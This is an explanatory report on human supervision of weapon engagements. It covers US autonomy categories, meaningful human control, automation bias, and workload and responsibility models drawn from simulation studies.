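# Human Supervision of Weapon Engagement Decisions: What Simulation Experiments Show About Meaningful Human Control

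## What an operator supervises when a weapon engages a target

In a supervised weapon engagement, machines carry out part of an attack while a person either approves the attack or watches it and can stop it. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to attack to the weapon's effect. The machine's part may be small, as when a missile steers itself onto a ship that a sailor chose, or it may cover nearly everything up to the moment of firing. Navies have supervised air-defence guns and missiles in this way since the later Cold War, and armies now do the same with drones that carry image-recognition software. Some machines, called decision-support systems, only analyse data and recommend targets or actions, and a person decides whether to act on the recommendations.

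Governments rely heavily on the operator who supervises a weapon. If the operator has enough information and time when approving an attack, lawyers can treat it as the operator's decision and ask the usual questions about it afterwards. If the operator merely confirms whatever appears on a screen, the machine has in effect made the decision, even though the paperwork looks the same. Telling these cases apart is difficult, and the first step is to establish what the operator has in front of them at each stage of an attack.

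### One engagement, step by step

US doctrine divides an attack on a fleeting target into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. When studying supervision, it helps to split "target" into selecting a target and approving the attack, since different people can do each, and to call the firing itself "release".

In a hypothetical case, a brigade is looking for a mobile rocket launcher in farmland that includes a village. An operator twenty kilometres back controls a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles until it has a target and then dives onto it. Recognition software processes the drone's camera images.

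To find the launcher, the software scans the picture for anything shaped like a military vehicle and draws a box around each candidate. The operator sees a map, a video feed and the boxes. She chose the search area and can stop the mission at any time by recalling the drone. But the software draws boxes only around objects that score above a threshold, which an engineer or staff officer probably set weeks earlier. If a launcher under a tarpaulin scores just below that threshold, it doesn't get a box.

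Fixing means determining where the candidate is and what it is. The software computes coordinates and attaches a label with a confidence figure, such as "rocket launcher, 87%". The operator can zoom in, ask for a second sensor or overrule the label. She can't easily find out what the 87% is based on, or whether the training images included the local timber lorries, which look similar to rocket launchers from above.

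The software then tracks the vehicle, keeping the box on it as it moves. People find tracking tedious, and machines mostly do it well. A typical failure is a swap, in which the launcher passes behind a barn, a farm truck comes out on the other side, and the box follows the truck. The operator sees one unbroken track, so she will know to drop it and start again only if she was watching the barn when the swap happened.

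The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines target selection as the identification of an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Software may rank the candidates beforehand. An operator who compares four vehicles and picks one has clearly selected a target. It is less clear what she contributes when the screen shows only one highlighted vehicle and a button, although formally she has done the same thing.

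Approval is the judgement that an attack on the selected target should go ahead now. It depends on whether the target is lawful, who else is nearby, and whether the rules of engagement (the military's own orders on when its people may use force) permit the attack. The operator may have the authority to approve, or it may belong to a commander who watches the same video elsewhere with a legal adviser. Software may estimate the blast area and count down to the moment when the launcher reaches the village. Refusing approval at this point loses only the opportunity to attack.

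After release, the drone dives and the operator has only seconds to stop it. An operator with a working radio link can wave off some loitering munitions during the dive, but no one can call back an unguided rocket. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the link, though operators otherwise largely flew them until the final dive. The Department of Defense requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get further input from the operator, and if the link is jammed, it can only break off.

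After impact, software can compare images from before and after the strike and suggest that the target was destroyed. The operator then decides whether to strike again. She can no longer stop the first attack, but a mistake in the assessment affects the next one. If the brigade logs a farm truck as a destroyed launcher, it stops looking for the real launcher, and everyone trusts the software a little more.

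### The weapon categories of Directive 3000.09

The US categories depend almost entirely on who selects the target. Under the 2023 text of the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classes this last type as a kind of autonomous weapon, although people often present the three as successive levels of autonomy. A ship's gun that picks its own targets is therefore autonomous even if a sailor can switch it off.

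The semi-autonomous category is broad. The Department of Defense allows such a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator keeps control of the decision to select. In the invented case, the software could perform all of these functions and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous. Fire-and-forget missiles also qualify, including those that lock on only after launch. For these, the military relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the intended target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The operator's control over what the missile hits therefore depends on how well those measures work.

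The word "intends" also makes a weapon's category depend on how its users plan to operate it. Anduril, a US defence company, says its Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other under one operator. It has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene. Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the drones could be autonomous weapons but are reportedly operated as semi-autonomous ones. If so, a change of procedure alone could put the same aircraft in a different category. This also makes weapons very hard to classify from outside. Analysts still disagree about whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones chose their own targets in Libya, and STM, the manufacturer, disputes that they did. Examining a recovered drone might reveal its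 capabilities, but not how much its users had allowed it to do.

A weapon also does not need modern AI to count as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s, and arguably met the definition then.

An operator can select a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security treats it as somewhat open whether "any armored vehicle" would qualify, but the directive's glossary explicitly excludes general classes of target. Just Security's other example is more troubling. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area. If they may, software is deciding which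 tanks belonged to the formation, and it becomes hard to say what the commander selected.

A weapon's category determines how much review it gets. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

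Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that its interface, doctrine and training demonstrably allow people to exercise judgement over the use of force. The exemption lets semi-autonomous weapons skip this review, even though a person's approval matters most for these weapons. The armed services must still test them and certify their operators' training, but this means the services are checking their own systems.

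These rules may soon change, or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) worried about a rapid revision and asked what would offset the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a wider definition that would treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including software that the present directive seems to leave out.

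### In the loop, on the loop, and what happens if nobody answers

Outside the Pentagon, people usually describe the human as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must act before the weapon attacks. A human on the loop watches a weapon that attacks by itself, and can stop it. A human out of the loop has no role after the weapon is activated. These terms match the US categories only roughly.

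| Position of the human | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The operator, often from machine suggestions | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead, and the operator can't stop it | Autonomous, without supervision |

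Researchers on cockpit automation use more precise terms, which also work well for weapons. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. These terms apply to single functions, so one weapon can use both. The munition in the invented case might switch its camera between candidates by exception and dive only by consent.

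The column on doing nothing is important because operators get tired, look away, lose the link or fail to decide. Under control by consent, any of these results in no attack, which may be harmful if the launcher then fires on the village, while under control by exception the result is an attack. A veto also has to arrive in time, and "human on the loop" covers both a supervisor with five minutes and one with four seconds. If jamming cuts the link and the weapon keeps selecting targets, the supervisor is out of the loop, however the manufacturer describes the weapon.

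US military thinking seems to anticipate a move from management by consent to management by exception. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and envisions systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement about the present is compatible with the doctrine's passage about future systems. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon under management by exception could satisfy that definition, which doesn't require prior approval.

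### Meaningful human control as conditions one could test

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that introduced it into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said the phrase should require predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability to some standard.

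The roboticist Noel Sharkey came at it from the operator's side. His scale of control has five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a human chooses.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involved.

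Sharkey wanted level 1, in which a person is fully aware of the situation, thinks actively about the attack, has enough time to do so and can abort quickly. He thought level 2 could be acceptable if the person really deliberated about each target. He rejected level 3, the plainest form of management by consent, because he expected people to go along with the machine. He thought level 4, management by exception, was worse because the time limit discourages doubt.

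Sharkey and the Pentagon disagree about the operator with one highlighted vehicle and a button. Her weapon can qualify as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition even if she falls short of Sharkey's standard. His objection is partly empirical, and it is stronger the more often operators in that position approve bad proposals.

Put together, these proposals come down to five conditions, each of which an investigator could try to test.

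- Information: the person approving the attack can see the target and its surroundings as they are now. A tester could drive a bus into the scene shortly before approval and check whether the operator notices.
- Time: the gap between the machine's proposal and the last moment at which a refusal works is longer than a proper check takes. Both can be measured with a stopwatch.
- Ability to intervene: an abort command stops the weapon before it has its effect. The test is to send the command at random moments, some with the link degraded, and count how often it works.
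- Understanding of the system: operators know when the software tends to fail. They can predict its result on a set of pictures, and a tester can compare their predictions with what it does.
- Accountability: afterwards an investigator can name the person who made each decision, and that person had the authority and a realistic chance to decide otherwise. Logs and orders can answer part of this. No laboratory can settle all of it.

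None of the five conditions has a defined threshold. The literature on control mostly doesn't specify, for example, how many aborts in a hundred have to work, and the answer presumably differs depending on whether the target is a missile about to hit a ship or a parked lorry. The conditions also conflict with each other. More information takes longer to read, and an operator with twenty seconds may be better off with less of it.

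### Judgement, control or command

The United States has avoided the word "control". The Department of Defense asks for weapons designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when people use force, but its directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that the US Mission to the United Nations, in a 2016 statement, called the vagueness deliberate because the right level depends on the environment. This argument has some merit, because a ship's crew facing thirty missiles can't approve each interception, and a rule strict enough for strikes near a village would leave the ship undefended.

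A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that the phrase requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of the weapon or a human in the loop. A commander who assesses an area, decides to launch and then leaves the weapon to operate by itself can meet this requirement.

The directive is fairly specific about some of the five conditions and thin on others. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training in the system's limits. Its time limits concern how long the weapon may take over an engagement, and it sets no minimum time for a person to think. The word "appropriate" is hard to apply in practice because nothing can clearly fail it. If a trial found that operators approved nine out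 of ten false targets, a critic would call that inappropriate, and I suspect most officers would agree, but the directive contains no number that either could cite.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) drop "control" for a different reason. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them, and so limits what robots could do for an army. They draw on Australian doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how subordinates carry out orders. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. They also note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful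 human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

This describes one person directing many machines well, since nobody can steer forty drones by hand. The analogy with subordinates is weaker. Mission command rests on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues say that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. A lieutenant who misreads an order can explain herself and be punished by a court, but responsibility for a drone's error in carrying out an order returns to the commander. The commander then needs to have known how the drone would behave, so the condition about understanding the system applies here too. Changing the word to "command" moves the person's decision earlier and makes it easier to neglect information and intervention after launch.

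### Control by a chain of people

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof, a lawyer who studied how Western militaries plan strikes, argues that control is distributed across an organisation and that too much of this debate is about one operator at one screen. Her example is a conventional air strike with a satellite-guided bomb. Before the aircraft takes off, analysts develop the target, specialists choose the weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, lawyers give advice and a commander approves the strike. The pilot may receive a set of coordinates and never see the building. If meaningful control had to rest with whoever releases the weapon, even this ordinary strike by a human pilot would arguably lack it.

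Showing that control is spread across many people doesn't show that there is enough of it. The description is still hard to dispute, and it is a reason not to read too much into any experiment that puts a single volunteer in front of a "fire" button. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, which planning alone secures only while circumstances still match the plan. A bridge stays where it is, but a launcher moves, and only somebody with a current picture and a working link can notice that a bus has stopped beside it. In Ekelhof's example people chose the building, whereas planners who send out a weapon that selects its own targets choose only an area and a kind of object. When an attack goes wrong after twelve people have each relied on the one before, there may be nobody who made the decision.

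One person need not meet all five conditions, since analysts can supply the information and a commander can be accountable. But when circumstances can change after launch, someone near the end of the chain still needs the time and the means to stop the attack.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Whether people use the options the arrangement gives them is a psychological question, and there are names for two opposite ways they can fail.

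Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated aids in aviation in the 1990s, distinguished two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the software labels a timber lorry "rocket launcher, 87%", and the operator approves the attack even though the logs are plainly visible in the video. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. For example, software that normally marks civilians near a target fails to mark a civilian bus, and the operator lets the attack proceed even though the bus is in full view.

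Algorithm aversion, the reverse, means rejecting or discounting machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it still outperformed a human forecaster. Suppose the software mistook a tractor for a launcher on Monday. On Thursday it correctly identifies the launcher, but the operator dismisses the label in favour of a report from a spotter who has been wrong more often, and the launcher fires on the village.

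Experiments have found both patterns, sometimes in rather similar tasks. How often an operator agrees with the software doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, 90 of them correct, and the operator approves 90. She may have caught all ten mistakes, or she may have rejected ten proposals at random, which on average would let nine wrong targets through and turn away nine correct ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which proposals were wrong. An experimenter can set this in advance, but after a real strike it often takes an investigation to establish whether even one target was correct.

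## What models of attention, time and error predict about a supervisor

Target-detection software can do well in tests and still be wrong in half of its alerts, because most of what a drone's camera passes over is not a target. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the operator's state of mind. Other simple models set limits on how many alerts one person can check, give a rule for when she should defer to advice that contradicts her own judgment, and estimate roughly how much of the outcome she determines. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative and don't describe any actual weapon.

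### Base rates

Suppose a sensor passes over 1,000 objects, of which 50 are targets. The classifier flags 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. That gives 45 true alerts and 47.5 false ones, so about 49% of the alerts are correct. This percentage depends heavily on the base rate, the share of objects that are targets, so a buyer can't work it out from the manufacturer's 90% and 5% figures alone. With the same classifier, about 95% of alerts would be correct if half of the objects were targets, and about 8% if only five in a thousand were.

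The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the number of targets for each non-target:

odds that an approved object is a target = base-rate odds × (share of targets flagged ÷ share of non-targets flagged) × (share of true alerts approved ÷ share of false alerts approved)

The base-rate odds of a real target are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The classifier multiplies them by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which gives 18 to 19. An operator who approves 90% of the true alerts and 30% of the false ones multiplies the odds by another 3. She approves 40.5 real targets and 14.25 wrong ones, so 74% of her approvals are correct. An operator who approves 95% of all alerts leaves the odds unchanged. She approves 42.75 real targets and about 45 wrong ones, so the share of correct approvals stays at 49%.

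The careful operator rejects 4.5 real targets, on top of the five that the classifier never flagged, but she prevents about 31 wrong attacks that the other operator would allow. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss a launcher compared with wrongly attacking a truck.

The 70% figure is the weak point of the example. False alerts come from the farm vehicles that looked enough like launchers to fool the software, not from a random sample. An operator who easily recognises ordinary trucks may do much worse on these, particularly if she sees the same image that the software processed. A tester therefore has to measure how often she rejects actual false alerts.

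Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the software raises an alert. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had students sort simulated factory items into good and defective ones, aided by a red or green signal. One system almost never missed a defect, but only 51% of its red signals were right, even though 40% of all items were defective. The students rated its ability to distinguish items at 3.6 out of 7. They gave 5.9 to a system that distinguished items equally well but had a different threshold. People seem to judge a system largely by its false alarms, so if an army sets the threshold low to miss nothing, its operators may discount the alerts. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) describes a similar problem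 in intensive-care wards, called "alarm fatigue", in which staff respond less to alarms because so many require no action.

### Workload

Checking false alerts takes time, and the simplest measure of whether there is enough of it is utilisation, the share of working time that an operator spends busy:

utilisation = alerts per hour × hours needed to review each alert

If 60 alerts arrive in an hour and each takes 90 seconds to review, they require 90 minutes of work, or 150% of one supervisor's time. She can review 40 in that hour, so 20 are left waiting. Those 20 targets may get away under management by consent, whereas under management by exception the weapon attacks them without a review.

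The same thing happens to the careful operator in the base-rate example if all 1,000 objects pass in an hour, because reviewing the 92.5 alerts would take 231% of her time. She has time to review only 40, chosen at random. If the system works by exception, it attacks the rest without review, and the share of correct attacks falls from 74% to about 57%, even though she judges each alert as accurately as before. If the system needs her consent for each attack, the share stays at 74%, but she approves fewer than 18 of the 50 real targets.

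Even a utilisation below 100% can be too high. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 90 seconds a review, that limit allows 28 alerts an hour. Part of the reason is that alerts arrive in clumps. In the standard textbook model of a queue, where alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review begins is

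average wait = review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If each review takes 90 seconds, an alert waits an average of three and a half minutes when the operator is busy 70% of the time, and thirteen and a half minutes when she is busy 90% of the time. Even at 70%, if she works through the alerts in order, a thirty-second veto window closes before she opens the alert in more than six cases out of ten.

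*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages, though they can look comfortable, put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. This may not matter much for a robot that can pause until somebody comes, but it could for a drone closing on a village, which can't always pause.

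The utilisation calculation also assumes a fixed review time. Real operators presumably hurry when a queue builds up, and some reviews reported from recent wars were far shorter than 90 seconds. Cutting reviews from 90 to 40 seconds lowers utilisation from 150% to 67%, but this solves the problem only if the operator still rejects 70% of the false alerts.

### How many vehicles one person can run

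A related formula gives the number of vehicles that one operator can handle, which robotics researchers call fan-out. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably with nobody attending to it, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable state. While one vehicle runs by itself, she can attend to others, so

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

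A drone that can operate unattended for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of six. With six such drones, the operator is busy for all 360 seconds of each cycle, a utilisation of 100%. The 70% limit would allow only four. The formula also assumes that each drone needs attention exactly when the operator has finished with the previous one.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the denominator:

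fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 90 seconds, the illustrative fan-out drops from six to three. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another drone's problem or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. When Cummings and Mitchell put waits from a simulation into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, mostly because operators were slow to notice that a drone needed them. They treat even the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a person will manage.

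Researchers still use the version of the model that leaves out waiting. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality table for supervising inspection drones, used it to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15. In its pilot studies, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and each manual intervention lasted about 38 seconds, including five for the pilot to understand the situation. This method is reasonable for choosing test conditions, because the experimenters then observe how pilots cope, but it would be a poor way to decide how many armed drones to give one soldier.

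Fan-out also assumes that the robots are alike and work separately. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on systems for one person commanding an offensive swarm, notes that a single command to many robots spreads the interaction time across all of them. An operator can send forty drones to search a wood about as quickly as she can send one. But if the drones find twelve vehicles in different places, somebody still has to look at each vehicle. Group commands save time on steering, but they save time on approvals only if the operator approves targets as a group and so checks each one less.

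### When to yield to an adviser who disagrees

Given enough time, the operator will sometimes disagree with the software. Suppose she thinks a vehicle is a farm truck and the software labels it a rocket launcher. She is right 72% of the time for either type of vehicle. The software is right with probability q, their errors are independent, and launchers and trucks are equally common.

When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that she is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.72 × (1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is 0.28 × q. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

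chance that she is right, given a disagreement = 0.72(1 − q) ÷ [0.72(1 − q) + 0.28q]

If the adviser is right 50% of the time, the formula gives 0.36 ÷ 0.50, or 72%, the same as before the advice. She should ignore such an adviser, even when it agrees with her. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.072 ÷ 0.324, or 22%, so she should accept that the vehicle is probably a launcher. The break-even point is an adviser who is right 72% of the time, so under these assumptions the rule is to believe whichever of the two is more accurate.

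With the 90% adviser, she should change her mind whenever they disagree, about 32 times in 100 cases, so her final answer will always match the software's. She can improve on the software only if she knows which of her own judgements are likely to be right. Suppose her 72% is an average over equal numbers of clear cases, where she is right 94% of the time, and murky ones, where she is guessing. If she keeps her own view in the clear cases and defers in the murky ones, she will be right 92% of the time, slightly better than the software alone. It's therefore useful to know how well an operator's confidence tracks her accuracy, which an average score doesn't measure.

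Outside a laboratory, the first assumption to drop is that launchers and trucks are equally common. If only 5% of the vehicles are launchers, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher start at 1 to 19. The software's "launcher" label multiplies those odds by 9, and the operator's contrary view multiplies them by 0.28 ÷ 0.72. The chance that the vehicle is a launcher is then about 16%. Because the base rate is so low, she should stick with "truck" even though the software is more accurate than she is.

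Under the general rule in Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper, the evidence needed before acting also depends on the value of each kind of correct and incorrect decision. If wrongly attacking a truck is ten times as bad as letting a launcher go, the operator should attack only when the probability of a launcher exceeds about 91% (odds of 10 to 1). In the original case, the 90% adviser raises her estimate of that probability to only 78%, so she should believe the software and still refuse approval.

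When the operator and the software disagree, the more accurate of the two is right in most cases, even if they share many mistakes. Shared mistakes mainly make their agreement less reliable. If the 72% accurate operator and the 90% accurate software make independent errors, they are right about 96% of the time when they agree. If the operator also gets wrong everything that the software gets wrong, this drops to 88%. An operator who confirms a label by looking at the same blurred video the software used should therefore be less reassured by a match than one who has a second sensor.

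All of this presupposes that she knows how accurate the adviser is. She may have only a figure from trials on other terrain.

### Measuring the person's own contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on how much a person adds. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. For outcomes with probabilities p, the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. In their weapon example, Y is the machine's classification of an object and Z is whether the weapon ends up engaging it. The human share is

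Resp(Z) = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the engagement that remains once the machine's classification is known. The person scores 0 if the classification fully predicts the engagement and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all.

Suppose the careful operator from the base-rate example never attacks an object without an alert. Alerts occur for 9.25% of objects, and she approves about 59% of them, so her response to an alert is nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss (0.975 bits). Averaged over all objects, her decisions contribute 0.090 bits. The weapon engages 5.5% of objects, which has an entropy of 0.306 bits, so her share of that entropy is 0.090 ÷ 0.306, or about 29%. The table compares her with the operator who approves 95% of everything and with one who tosses a coin for each alert.

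| Operator (illustrative) | Real targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Approvals that are correct | ResQu score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40.5 | 14.25 | 74% | 29% |
| Approves 95% | 42.75 | 45.1 | 49% | 6% |
| Tosses a coin | 22.5 | 23.75 | 49% | 34% |

The score distinguishes the careful operator from the habitual approver, but it gives the coin-tosser a higher score than either. This is because it measures how far the outcome departs from what the machine's output would predict, and random departures raise it as much as sensible ones. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their theoretical work by assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows the machine's characteristics. Anyone who computes the score from real behaviour needs to report accuracy alongside it.

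The model's main prediction, which follows from the rule about deference, is that a rational operator's share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects, and rises as she gets better at it. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average non-target on the observed scale. In their weapon example, her share drops below 20% when the machine's ability is more than double hers, and to nearly zero when it is more than triple. Her share goes up again if she and the designers weigh errors very differently, because she then has good reason to depart from the machine's recommendations. For example, an operator who worries much more about civilians than the designers did would have a larger share even with an excellent classifier.

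The model gives the same score to an operator in the loop and one on the loop, because in both arrangements she decides whether to engage or abort. The only difference is which choice requires her to act. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that the distinction matters less than people think. But the model leaves out time and fatigue, so it doesn't cover cases where she fails to respond, which is where the two arrangements differ most.

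The factory task with red and green signals tested these predictions. In the first of two experiments, 60 students decided whether rectangles came from a longer, "defective" group or a shorter, "intact" one. The experimenters varied the signal's accuracy and made the task easy or hard by changing how much the groups overlapped. Each student did 100 trials with each of two systems, and only the second 50 with each counted.

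| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

A second experiment, with 30 other students, again paired a weak student with a strong system. The measured share was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. When the strong system's threshold was very different from the students' own, the prediction was 73% and the measured share was 85%. Across the six conditions, the correlation between prediction and average result was 0.98, so the model ranks situations well. But its prediction was far too low for a person supervising a machine much better than herself, which is the case that matters most for advanced weapons.

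The weak students' extra contribution made the results worse. With the strong system, they performed below what the system could do alone, and Douer and Meyer note that they would have done better by copying its signal. They overestimated their own ability, a mild form of algorithm aversion, so a high human share should not be read as good control. Still, the students were sorting rectangles for small rewards, had 30 seconds for each, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. An operator without that feedback could rely on the system too much or too little.

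### What a responsibility score leaves out

"Responsibility" in this model means causal responsibility, the person's effect on the outcome. Douer and Meyer distinguish it from role responsibility (the duties someone has been given), legal liability and moral responsibility. A low score doesn't determine any of the other three. The operator who approves 95% of alerts has a score of 6% because she barely checks them, and a court might well regard that as negligence. The formula also leaves out the commander who sent out the weapon and the engineer who set the threshold.

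The score can also undervalue a good supervisor. Suppose a machine sorts 2,000 objects and flags 1,000 of them, ten wrongly. An operator who stops only those ten attacks and approves the other 990 scores about 4%. Douer and Meyer conclude that simplistic demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their argument is good when the person can't tell right alerts from wrong ones, but it doesn't cover this operator, whose small share comes entirely from preventing wrong attacks.

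People blame operators for results the operators could hardly have changed. Douer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a common fault in a dairy factory, where the best a worker could do was follow the automation. The worker's calculated share of responsibility was zero, but managers and other outside observers tended to assign much more. The students in the rectangle experiments, by contrast, judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own, perhaps because they had just used the system themselves.

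An average over many decisions is little help to an investigator examining one wrong strike. In 2023, Douer and Meyer proposed two further measures that apply to single events. The first compares what a rational person would conclude from all the evidence with what she would conclude from the machine's information alone, and from her own alone. The second rates how reasonable the supervisor's action was, given what she knew and the value of each possible outcome. As published, the second score depends on the units used for those values. A choice that is worse by one unit scores 37%, but the same loss expressed as ten smaller units scores practically zero. An investigator would therefore have to set the units before looking at the case.

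Other researchers base responsibility on what would have happened if people had acted differently. In an older approach that Douer and Meyer describe, a person's responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly in other people's actions, that would make that person's action decisive. If three officers approve a strike and two approvals would have been enough, one other officer has to change sides before any officer's vote is decisive, so each officer's responsibility is one half. This approach at least takes account of the chain of people behind an attack. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also compares a decision with the alternatives, and its measure of blameworthiness includes the cost of each alternative.

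Courts don't use such fractions directly. In criminal cases the prosecution must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. In ordinary civil cases a claimant who shows that causation was more likely than not recovers in full, and one who doesn't recovers nothing, although under comparative negligence a court can divide the damages. An expert witness could use a ResQu score of 29% to show how much the operator could have affected the result, but the score is neither the probability that she caused the harm nor a percentage of the damages. The court would decide separately whether she should have acted differently.

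## Control-station simulations with one operator and several weapons or drones

The calculations about queues and deference need figures for how long an operator takes to handle an alert, how often she misses one and when she defers to the software. Researchers have collected these figures mostly in simulated control stations, where a volunteer supervises several simulated missiles or drones. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) explain the military's interest in this kind of supervision. Networked forces increasingly expect one person to manage several processes at once, and under time pressure the mission depends on how well that person divides attention between them.

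### The console and what it records

A typical console has one screen showing a map of the vehicles, their routes and the targets, and another showing camera pictures, schedules or messages. The vehicles fly themselves, but the volunteer's attention is occasionally needed when a new target appears, a danger zone spreads across a route, or the software marks a soldier as an enemy. Between sessions the researchers change one or two things, such as the number of vehicles, how often the software errs or how much it does before a person acts. They also plant errors so that they know which labels the volunteer should have rejected.

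Many simulations add a second task, such as answering typed questions from an imaginary superior, and some add time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan a strike by matching missiles to missions, and changed the time requirements towards the end to put them under pressure. They hypothesized that people who run short of time rely more on the automation to keep up.

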